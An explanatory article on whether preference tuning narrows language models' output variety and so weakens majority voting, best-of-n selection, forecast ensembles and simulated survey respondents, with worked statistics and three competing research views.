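# Does preference tuning weaken voting, ensembles and simulated crowds of language models?

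## Four techniques that combine many answers, and how models are tuned

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick their words partly at random, so asking one the same question twice often produces different answers. Several techniques combine many answers from one model or from several. They can take a vote on the solution to a maths problem, pick the best of eight drafts of a letter, pool forecasts or simulate an opinion poll. Almost all models in use today have also gone through preference tuning, which is training on judgements of which answer is better, and researchers have often reported that it makes a model's answers more alike. They disagree about whether the tuning removes the variety these techniques need.

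### What a sample is

A language model produces an answer one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress in their tutorial, *The Token Not Taken*, that under controlled conditions the scoring involves no chance, so any randomness comes from the decoder's choice of token.

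Even the choice of token need not be random. A decoder can take the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding and gives the same text on every run. It can also draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. To do this, it divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token and each as long as that token's probability, then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose segment the number falls in.

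The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over every answer it could give. That distribution is too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different sequences of twenty tokens, but drawing from it is easy. A sample is one answer drawn from the distribution, and the within-question spread is how much samples for the same question differ from each other. Many different texts can reach the same conclusion, so the probability that the model answers 18 is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that conclude "the answer is 18".

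The usual dial for the spread is temperature, written T. The decoder divides every score by T before applying softmax, so that token i with score z_i gets the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

This amounts to raising each of the original probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one, which is how *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) puts it, and it makes plain that T = 1 leaves the distribution as it was. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a customer-service program has four possible next steps:

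| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, looking up the order is about three times as likely as escalating the case. At 0.5 it is ten times as likely, and at 2 it is less than twice as likely. Changing the temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution produced by training but keeps the ranking the same. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Decoders often add a cut-off. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

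Users cannot always change the temperature. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software library that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### How developers train a model, stage by stage

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a huge amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a useful example, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI has published the data and intermediate versions of every stage. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained the same way in two shorter stages, one on selected maths,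 code and question-answering text and one on long documents.

The result is a base model, which mostly just continues text. Asked "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (an example from Lambert's 2025 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The line between base models and other models has blurred somewhat, since Olmo 3's developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of base training. A recent base model therefore isn't quite an untouched starting point for comparisons.

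Everything after this is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model is still trained to predict the next token, but on questions paired with good answers. SFT trains the model to imitate each answer and doesn't compare answers with one another. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, used about 10,000 such examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly written by other language models.

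Preference tuning starts from comparisons. In its simplest form the data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. There are two main ways to learn from them:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would favour and to express this as a single number. They then sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become likelier. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point holds the process in check.
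- Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It works on the pairs themselves and widens the gap between the probability of the chosen answer and that of the rejected one. Often, Lambert notes, both probabilities fall and the rejected answer's falls further.

Most of the popular datasets for DPO now contain judgments from a strong language model instead of from people. For Olmo 3, according to Lambert, the chosen answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a related model with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the difference between the two is what matters.

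Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest stage and usually the last. A program scores each answer, so human preferences play no part in the scoring. If the problem is to sum the primes below 20, the program looks for 77 in the answer. If the problem is to write code, it runs the code against a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Developers repeatedly sample many answers to many such problems and train the model to make the correct ones more likely.

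Of the four stages, only preference tuning uses preferences by design, but the others can use them too. Developers sometimes sample a batch of answers, keep those that a reward model scores highest, and use them as examples for another round of SFT. The final stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, mixed checkable problems with rewards from preference models. The order of the stages can also vary, and the leading companies run many rounds and publish few details. It is therefore risky to attribute the difference between a base model and a finished one to preference tuning. Olmo 3 is useful here because its models were trained by different routes. Its Think and Instruct models went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn, while its RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RLVR.

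### The four procedures

Majority voting is the simplest of the techniques. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled 40 solutions to the same problem, discarded the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest at $2 each. The right answer is $18, but a solution that leaves out the muffins gives $26. Voting is expected to help because sound solutions, however different, should all reach $18, while faulty ones should go wrong in different ways and split their votes. It only works if a program can tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays.

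Best-of-n selection suits the essay better. The user samples n answers, a scorer rates each one, and the user keeps the highest-rated. Someone who needs a letter to a landlord about broken heating might have a model write eight drafts and let a reward model choose. For computer code, a set of tests can replace the reward model. Best-of-n doesn't change the language model, unlike the rounds of SFT on high-scoring answers, where developers train the model on those answers. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing for each query.

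A forecast ensemble combines several probability forecasts into one. For *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) took 31 yes-or-no questions from a public forecasting tournament, on subjects from interest rates to air quality in India. They asked twelve models each question three times, gave them its background and the rules for settling it, and told them to answer as an expert forecaster would. The median of the answers was the crowd's forecast. If five forecasts of an interest-rate cut by March are 20, 30, 35, 40 and 70 per cent, the ensemble's forecast is 35 per cent. One can also ask a single model many times and take the median, but this averages out only the random variation between its answers, not the errors they share. Schoenegger and colleagues chose models of very different sizes, from different companies and countries, in the hope that their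 errors would differ.

Simulated respondents take the place of people in a survey. The method, also called silicon sampling, comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They turned the demographic details of real participants in large American surveys into short first-person backstories, along the lines of "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." Each backstory ended where an answer should begin, and the model filled it in. A town council could use the method to gauge opinion on a new parking charge by writing 500 backstories that match the town's census, putting the question after each, and counting the replies. Drawing the backstories from a representative survey corrects for the fact that the model's training text comes from the internet, which doesn't represent the population fairly. But it can't correct how the model answers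 for a given background, so the method assumes that those answers match what real people with that background would say.

Two of these techniques were first used on models without preference tuning. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only to predict text, and Wang and colleagues ran some of their main experiments on PaLM, a pretrained Google model that they did not train further. The 2024 forecasting crowd, by contrast, consisted mostly of chat models.

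### If every answer comes out the same

Suppose that a model, given the duck egg problem, answers $18 in 60 of 100 samples, $26 in 25, and something else in the rest. If tuning then pushes nearly all of the probability onto a single answer, a vote over forty samples returns the same answer as one sample, which takes a fortieth of the computation. Similarly, the scorer chooses between eight copies of the same letter, the model that forecasts 35 per cent gives that forecast every time, and the 500 residents of the simulated town give only a handful of different responses.

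If tuning makes answers alike, more samples may add nothing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) raises this concern for majority voting and for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) raises it for simulated respondents. The standard method treats each call to the model as one draw from the answers that people of a certain description would give, but the paper argues that tuned models do not make such draws. Sameness is not always a loss, since voting is unnecessary when a model answers $18 a hundred times out of a hundred.

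Answers to the duck-egg problem can be alike or different in at least three ways. They may differ only in wording, as in "she makes $18 a day" and "her daily income is 18 dollars". They may differ in the path to the solution, where one subtracts three eggs and then four, and another adds three and four first and then subtracts seven. Or they may differ in the final answer, such as 18 and 26. A model can lose one kind of variety and keep another, for instance by wording a single solution in many ways.

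The techniques don't all depend on the same kind of variety. A vote counts only final answers, so differences in wording don't affect it. But the argument for voting also depends on variety in how solutions reach their answers, because only solutions that approach the problem differently can be expected to make different mistakes. In a simulated poll, only the option each respondent picks matters. In the letter to the landlord, variety in wording can't be separated from variety in answers, because the text is itself the answer.

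Researchers also measure different kinds of variety. Karouzos and colleagues separately measure variety in wording (how many distinct runs of words the answers contain, relative to what random drawing would give), meaning (how far apart the answers lie once software has turned them into vectors) and logic (whether a classifier finds that one answer contradicts another). Jang and colleagues measure only how often the model picks each option, and compare those shares with a target using total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences, and it ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. A model that always picks A when it should pick A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent scores 0.3. Neither study directly measures variety in reasoning paths. Karouzos and colleagues remove the reasoning that some models write before they respond, so a model that reaches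 the same response by ten different routes would count as having no variety.

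## What each technique needs from its samples

### Independent samples from a changed distribution

Repeated samples from one model on one prompt are independent, because the decoder uses fresh random numbers for each answer. Preference tuning changes the distribution that the samples come from, but not their independence. If a tuned model answers $18 in ninety-five samples out of a hundred, the samples are still a hundred independent votes. Rolls of a loaded die are independent in the same way. Most of them come up six, but for anyone who knows the die's bias, one roll gives no clue to the next.

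Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this on published samples from a small post-trained Llama model, which had attempted 500 competition maths problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. If the samples within a session were correlated, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions more than expected by chance. It hardly did, and the correlation within a question was 0.0007. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) describes a similar test with eight language-model classifiers and 20 prompts, in which the classifiers' answers were independent within a prompt but correlated across prompts.

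Correlation across prompts comes from differences in difficulty. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and 10 per cent of the time on the other half. Two answers to a randomly chosen question are each right with probability 0.5, but if one is right, the question is probably easy, and the other is then right with probability 0.82. The correlation is 0.64 over the whole set and zero for any given question. In Bay and Yearick's data the pooled correlation was 0.40, nearly all of it from difficulty. Because of this correlation, someone estimating a model's average score learns more from new questions than from repeating old ones. The pooled figure doesn't imply that the votes on a single question are equivalent to only two or three independent ones.

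Careless sampling can create real links between a model's errors on different questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports no detectable structure across questions when every answer had its own random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator), but structure appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a seed or the same worked examples.

Suppose a model answers a question with X, Y or Z, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cubes of these probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing each cube by 0.16 gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This is sharpening, which *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) defines as any reweighting that enlarges the ratio between likely and unlikely outputs. Cubing is only a stand-in for tuning, which can also change the order of the answers, and this example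 doesn't show whether preference tuning is what sharpens real models.

### Averaging: what cancels and what stays

Averaging suits numerical answers, such as forecasts and estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, write the error of sample k on question j as

e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk.

Here μ is the model's overall bias, its average error over all questions. The term c_j is the additional error shared by all samples on question j, and it averages zero over the questions. The remaining error, u_jk, varies from sample to sample and averages zero within each question. For example, a model might overestimate the length of bridges by 10 metres on average and overestimate one bridge by another 40 metres, with its answers for that bridge varying by a few metres either way.

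Now average N samples on the same question. Both μ and c_j are present in every sample, so they come through whole, and only the remainders cancel. Let A be the variance of c_j across questions and B the average variance of u_jk within a question. Because the samples are independent given the question, the averaged remainder has variance B/N. The cross terms vanish because c_j and u_jk average zero, so the expected squared error is

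μ² + A + B/N.

More samples shrink the last term towards zero but don't change the other two. Taking the median instead doesn't solve this, because adding the same amount to every answer shifts the median by that amount too.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) sampled o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 320 times on each question of a graduate-level science test and averaged its answer probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but the bias did not change.

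The share of the variance that all samples on a question have in common is ρ = A/(A + B). Setting A + B/N equal to (A + B)/N_eff and solving gives the effective number of samples:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

N_eff is the number of answers with unrelated errors whose average would be as precise as that of the N at hand, leaving aside the overall bias, which averaging does not reduce. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for groups of people who tend to answer alike, such as members of one household. All N samples count if ρ is 0, and they count as only one if ρ is 1. For any ρ above 0, N_eff never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N grows.

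The median ρ was 0.906 for the rough numerical estimates that Fortuna and Bertalanič studied. Thirty samples are then worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1. A ρ this high is compatible with independence because the samples scatter independently around the same wrong value.

Now suppose tuning removes the spread. In the table, μ is zero and the error is scaled so that one answer from the untuned model has an expected squared error of 1.

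| Case | A | B | One answer | Average of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.906 | 0.094 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| Spread gone, shared error unchanged | 0.906 | 0 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| Spread gone, shared error larger | 0.950 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

When the spread is gone and the shared error is unchanged, averaging no longer helps, but nothing is lost, because one answer now does slightly better than thirty did before. The average gets worse only when the shared error grows, though a larger overall bias would have the same effect. In the last row, each single answer improves (from 1.000 to 0.950) while the average of thirty gets worse, so someone who scored only single answers would think the tuning had succeeded.

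Sharpening can also move the centre of the distribution while narrowing it. If X, Y and Z are forecasts of 30, 40 and 60 per cent, the average of many samples is 39 per cent before cubing the probabilities and 33 per cent after. This makes the average more accurate if the event doesn't happen and less accurate if it does. We can therefore conclude very little from a fall in B without checking how the shared error changed.

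ρ alone is also not a good measure of useful variety. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that a degraded model's answers scatter more widely, which raises B and so lowers ρ without reducing shared error. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) makes a related objection to Hägele and colleagues' main measure, the share of error due to variance. That share can rise towards 1 as accuracy improves, even when the model changes its answer less often.

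### Disagreement within a crowd

Forecast ensembles usually combine different models, whose errors may point in different directions. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between the error of such a crowd and the disagreement inside it. If x̄ is the average of N predictions x_i, and y is the true value, then

(x̄ − y)² = (1/N) Σ (x_i − y)² − (1/N) Σ (x_i − x̄)².

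The ensemble's error equals the mean error of its members minus their disagreement. To prove this, we write x_i − y as (x_i − x̄) + (x̄ − y), square it and average over the members. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average add up to zero. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) write out the identity for forecasts of yes-or-no events, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

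The five earlier forecasts of an interest-rate cut were 20, 30, 35, 40 and 70 per cent, with a mean of 39. If the cut doesn't come, the members' mean squared error is 0.1805 and their disagreement is 0.0284. Subtracting the disagreement leaves 0.1521, which is the squared error of the average forecast (0.39 squared). This subtraction works for any set of forecasts, so the average always does at least as well as its typical member, and its advantage is exactly the disagreement.

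More disagreement improves the ensemble provided that the members' own errors don't increase, as Krogh and Vedelsby noted. Changing the 70 per cent forecast to 95 more than doubles the disagreement, to 0.0694, but it raises the members' mean error by a larger amount, to 0.2630, so the ensemble's error rises to 0.1936. The extra disagreement came from one member getting worse. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, argue on similar grounds against maximising diversity, which they treat as one side of a trade-off.

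The identity gives another explanation of the table above. For N samples from a single model, the expected error of a member is μ² + A + B, and the expected disagreement is B(1 − 1/N). Subtracting the disagreement from the error gives μ² + A + B/N, the same error of the average as before. When tuning removes the within-question spread, the members' error falls by B and the disagreement falls by B(1 − 1/N), so the error of the average falls by only B/N.

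All of this assumes squared error and a plain mean. Wood and colleagues extend the result to several other measures of error, each with its own way of averaging. But when answers are simply right or wrong, as in voting, they found that the effect of disagreement depends on which answer is correct.

### Voting: the most probable answer wins

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. A large enough vote therefore returns the most probable answer. When that answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return it.

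The correct answer can win a vote without a majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that an answer with only 20 per cent of the samples can win if the other 80 per cent all differ from one another. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to the duck-egg problem, $18, in 30 per cent of its samples. If the mistake with the muffins produces $26 in 35 per cent, $26 wins the vote. If the other 70 per cent is instead split evenly among seven wrong answers, $18 wins comfortably. The model's accuracy on single answers is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict the result of the vote.

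On the 500 maths problems that Bay and Yearick analysed, the correct answer was the most common answer on 45 per cent of problems, but it made up more than half of the samples on only 20 per cent. So in more than half of the cases where voting succeeded, it did so because the wrong samples were split among different answers.

Cubing the probabilities of X, Y and Z leaves X in front, so the limit of the vote is the same. What changes is how soon the vote gets there. With three samples and ties broken at random, the vote returns X with probability 0.56 before cubing and 0.89 after. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a general bound: with K voters, m possible answers and a lead of γ between the two most probable ones, the vote returns the leader with probability at least

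1 − (m − 1) exp(−Kγ²/2).

Cubing widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.61, which cuts the number of samples needed for a 95 per cent guarantee from 185 to 20. The bound is cautious, and real votes settle with fewer samples. Sharpening reduces the computation needed for the vote to settle on X, whether or not X is correct.

Tuning lowers the limit of a vote only if it changes which answer is most probable on some questions, for instance by gathering scattered errors onto one plausible mistake. Sharpening can do this too if it acts on whole solutions instead of final answers. Suppose three solutions reach the correct answer, $18, with a probability of 0.2 each, and one reaches $26 with a probability of 0.4. The correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If each solution's probability is cubed and the results are rescaled to sum to 1, $26 gets 0.73, because the wrong solution was the most likely single solution.

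Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight solutions per problem from three models on three benchmarks. They compared an ordinary consensus with one that weighted each solution as if its probability had been raised to the fourth power. The weighted consensus did worse in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. The experiment concerned a sampling method and involved no tuning, but it illustrates how losing reasoning paths can harm a vote. A vote can withstand a large loss of variety among answers and still get worse when one dominant route to a wrong answer outweighs several moderately likely routes to the right one.

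Voting among different models is also limited because the models may share mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) calculates the chance that all M models agree on one wrong answer as the chance that they all err, multiplied by s^M, where s is the probability that an erring model picks the common wrong answer. If four models all err together on a tenth of the questions, they agree on a wrong answer for 0.6 per cent of all questions when s is 0.5, and for 6.6 per cent when s is 0.9. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves for yes-or-no questions that, when a common factor makes the models' errors correlated, the error rate of even the best way of combining them approaches a floor above zero as models are added. With models that are 80 per cent accurate and a correlation of 0.5 in the underlying factor, the paper's formula gives a floor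 of about 12 per cent.

### Best-of-n: one good sample is enough

Best-of-n asks less of the distribution. If a program can reliably recognise a correct answer, the user needs only one among the n samples. Each sample is wrong with probability 1 − p, so all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An answer with a probability of 0.05 would almost never win a large vote against a much more likely answer, but it would appear at least once in fifty samples 92 per cent of the time. On Bay and Yearick's maths problems, 256 samples included a correct answer for 88 per cent of the problems, while voting got 45 per cent right.

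For the same reason, best-of-n can lose a lot when unlikely answers become rarer. In the worked example, the effect of cubing depends on which answer is correct:

| Correct answer | Probability before | Probability after | Found in ten samples, before | Found in ten samples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.78 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

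If Z is correct, a vote over many samples fails both before and after, while best-of-ten goes from usually succeeding to usually failing.

Sharpening can make a correct answer more likely even when that answer starts out unlikely. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 and ninety wrong answers have 0.01 each, raising every probability to the power 1.5 and renormalizing lifts the correct answer to 0.26, because the smaller probabilities shrink by a larger factor. Consistent with this, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that strong sharpening lowered pass@k, but a mild exponent of 1.5 raised it when k was large.

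The formula applies to one question at a time, and putting a model's average accuracy into it overestimates the share of questions solved. The model from the earlier example gets half of all questions right 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy is 0.5, and 1 − 0.5^10 is 0.999, but the true share of questions solved in ten attempts is 0.83, since the hard half fails about a third of the time. If tuning then moves the easy questions to 99.9 per cent and the hard ones to 1 per cent, average accuracy rises from 0.500 to 0.505 while pass@10 drops from 0.83 to 0.55. Pass@10 drops because ten attempts now solve only about a tenth of the hard questions, which are the ones worth sampling ten times.

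In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that varying the prompt from sample to sample lowers the failure rate of best-of-n, provided that the variants differ in their chance of success and none is much worse than the original prompt. They found that this added variety may bring no improvement to majority voting.

When a reward model picks the answer, a correct sample also has to get the highest score, so the success rate usually falls short of 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a task with no single correct answer, such as writing a letter to a landlord, the gain from selection depends on how much the drafts' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight drafts scores on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, that is about 7.4. If tuning halves the standard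 deviation, the mean has to rise by 0.7 for the best of eight to be as good as before. If the mean rises by more, the user is better off even though selection contributes less.

### Simulation: the distribution is the answer

In a simulated poll, the shares of the different answers are the result, so sharpening directly distorts it. Suppose X, Y and Z are opinions on the new parking charge, and the town's true split is 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A faithful simulation of 500 residents gives about 250, 150 and 100. After cubing, it gives 391, 84 and 25. The total variation distance is half of 0.28 + 0.13 + 0.15, or 0.28, so 28 per cent of the simulated residents would have to change their answers to correct the poll. Simulating 50,000 residents would only estimate the wrong shares more precisely.

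Cubing the probabilities does this damage only if the original distribution was about right. A simulation needs only as much spread as the real population has. If the town actually splits 80, 15 and 5 percent, cubing reduces the total variation distance from 0.30 to 0.02.

That spread can come from differences between backstories or from differences among the answers to one backstory. If 250 backstories always lead to X, 150 to Y and 100 to Z, the poll gives the correct 50–30–20 split even though the model never varies its answer to a given backstory. If instead every backstory gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent and the model always picks the most probable answer, all 500 residents choose X.

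Correct totals can still hide an error. Suppose a town has equal numbers of drivers and non-drivers, with drivers opposing the charge by 70 to 30 and non-drivers supporting it by 70 to 30. Cubing turns both splits into roughly 93 to 7. The town still divides evenly overall, so checking the total would not reveal that the gap in support between the two groups has grown from 40 percentage points to 85.

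## Three positions on whether tuning does harm

The arithmetic shows what would happen if tuning narrowed a model's answers, moved their centre or changed the errors they share. It doesn't show which of these happens in real models, and researchers have reached three different conclusions about that. On the lost-variety view, tuning removes the variety that the techniques depend on. On the quality-control view, it mostly removes bad answers. On the shared-error view, variety was never the main constraint, because the answers tend to share the same errors. None of the papers behind these views covers all four techniques, so some of the predictions extend an argument to cases that weren't studied.

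### Tuning removes the variety these methods need

Karouzos and colleagues make this case for majority voting and pass@k, and Jang and colleagues make it for simulated respondents. Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. The techniques gain from samples that differ. Sixteen nearly identical correct solutions give a vote nothing that one solution didn't already give.
2. Post-training makes samples alike, and its objectives explain why. SFT fits the model to its example answers, so if those come from one or two teacher models, the model learns their narrow range. DPO then moves probability away from the less favoured answers. Any reward that scores one answer at a time is highest for a model that gives its best answer every time.
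3. The narrowing is in the model's parameters. Decoding settings only reshape the distribution that those parameters produce, so changing the settings can't restore the variety.
4. The techniques therefore lose much of their value on tuned models.

Jang and colleagues support the third step with a calculation. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70 and 30 per cent, and examined the scores it computed for the options. For some targets, the top option scored 14 higher than the runner-up, which at temperature 1 means odds of more than a million to one. Sampling divides this gap by the temperature. A 70–30 split needs a gap of about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be between 16 and 17, but OpenAI's interface allowed at most 2.

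If the argument is right, a vote among a tuned model's samples should give about the same result as a single sample. On a question that invites a popular misconception, the vote should produce the misconception more reliably than before tuning. Best-of-n should stop finding new solutions early, so that pass@k stops rising as k grows. Repeated forecasts from one model should be so similar that averaging them helps little. The damage should be worst in simulated polls, where more calls can't correct the share of each answer. Jang and colleagues extend the worry to simulated societies, synthetic training data and model judges, since these all treat repeated calls as draws from a distribution.

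Neither paper blames preference tuning alone. Karouzos and colleagues emphasize the training data, and Jang and colleagues found the same failure in a model whose developers describe SFT but no RLHF. The papers differ on whether the loss can be fixed without retraining. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that it "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", while Jang and colleagues offer two remedies that need only a different prompt. One is to ask the model to describe the whole distribution of answers in one reply, and the other is to vary the phrasing and the order of the options from call to call. So the third step is safer as a claim about decoding settings than about everything a user can do.

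### Most of what tuning removes was error or noise

The quality-control view comes from Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, and from Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. It starts from a different idea of what variety is for:

1. Variety is useful only among answers that are good enough to use. Random text is as varied as text can be, and worthless.
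2. Much of a base model's variety is of the useless kind, such as answers that wander off the question or break down into stray code. Tuning mostly removes these.
3. The useful content tends to survive inside the tuned model's answers. They are usually longer, and one of them can hold points that a base model spreads over several samples.
4. A fall in measured variety is therefore no evidence of harm until someone has checked what disappeared.

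Shypula and colleagues turn the first step into a measure called effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, this is the number of different meanings among the samples that pass a quality test, divided by the number of samples drawn. Suppose a base model writes ten drafts of the letter to the landlord, and only three are usable, each taking a different approach. The model scores 0.3. If a tuned model writes nine usable drafts out of ten, and they take five different approaches, it scores 0.5. The tuned model's drafts repeat one another more, but the tenant has more approaches to choose from. For computer programs, Shypula and colleagues accept that tuning increases repetition, but argue that the larger number of usable programs outweighs it.

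Lake and colleagues rely more on the third step. If asked whether the town should charge for parking, a base model might argue for the charge in two samples, argue against it in two, and drift off the subject in a fifth. A tuned model might set out both sides every time. Lake and colleagues call variety across samples distributional pluralism and variety within a single answer Overton pluralism, and they argue that tuning replaces the first with the second.

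On this view, voting should help less after tuning because single answers have improved. If voting takes a base model from 60 to 80 per cent accuracy and a tuned model from 90 to 91, the gain falls from 20 points to one, but the tuned model's vote is still 11 points more accurate. In best-of-n, more drafts should pass the quality test, so the best one should be at least as good as before. A single forecast from a tuned model should already include considerations that would appear only across separate samples from a base model, so averaging should add less.

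Simulated respondents are the hard case, because a reply that presents both sides of the parking debate may describe the town well, but it is not what any one resident would tick on a form. Lake and colleagues set aside research on opinions tied to identity because it concerns a different notion of diversity, so it would be unfair to read them as defending simulated polls. At most, their argument implies that a tuned model might report the town's split correctly if asked directly, which matches what Jang and colleagues found.

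Whether tuning appears to do harm depends a lot on the standard an output must meet. Shypula and colleagues' programming tasks were open-ended, and a program passed if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. That standard is reasonable for brainstorming but less informative about hard problems with one right answer, where best-of-n may depend on a solution that appears in one sample out of fifty. If tuning makes a model more reliable on easy problems but removes such rare solutions on hard ones, its average accuracy can rise while pass@k falls.

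### Shared errors set the limit

The shared-error view draws on Fortuna and Bertalanič for samples from one model, and on *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) for different models.

1. Combining answers cancels only the errors that differ between them.
2. Samples from one model can share most of their error on a question, as they did in Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation tasks.
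3. Different models often choose the same wrong answer too, even when they come from different developers, and the more accurate models do so more.
4. Extra disagreement that leaves the shared error alone will therefore gain little. The thing to change is the shared error itself.
5. Tuning need not be where the shared error comes from. Models learn from similar text, and some questions mislead almost everyone.

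The last step is the weakest. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only instruction-tuned models, so they had no untuned models to compare them with. Kim and colleagues related shared mistakes to developer, architecture, size and accuracy, but not to tuning. Their results are equally compatible with tuning being a cause and with it having no effect.

The fourth step has support from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They consider two models that judge the same false claims. If the models wrongly accept a claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is here the correlation between their errors, then both accept it with probability

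p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15 per cent reduces it to 6.8 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues measured a fall in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families, using verdicts read from the models' internal activations. Across their two ways of reading the activations, pairing different families made no consistent difference to how often both models accepted the same false claim.

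On this view, a majority vote will settle on the shared mistake however much the other answers vary. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models from two families on most of 198 hard science questions. Voting across models should have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent, although nobody can identify the best model without an answer key. Weak models outvoting strong ones may explain part of the gap, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, which is hard to explain by weakness alone.

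Best-of-n should suffer least if the checker is reliable. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions, so a checker that recognised correct answers would nearly always have found one. Shared errors become a problem again when a model does the scoring. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one.

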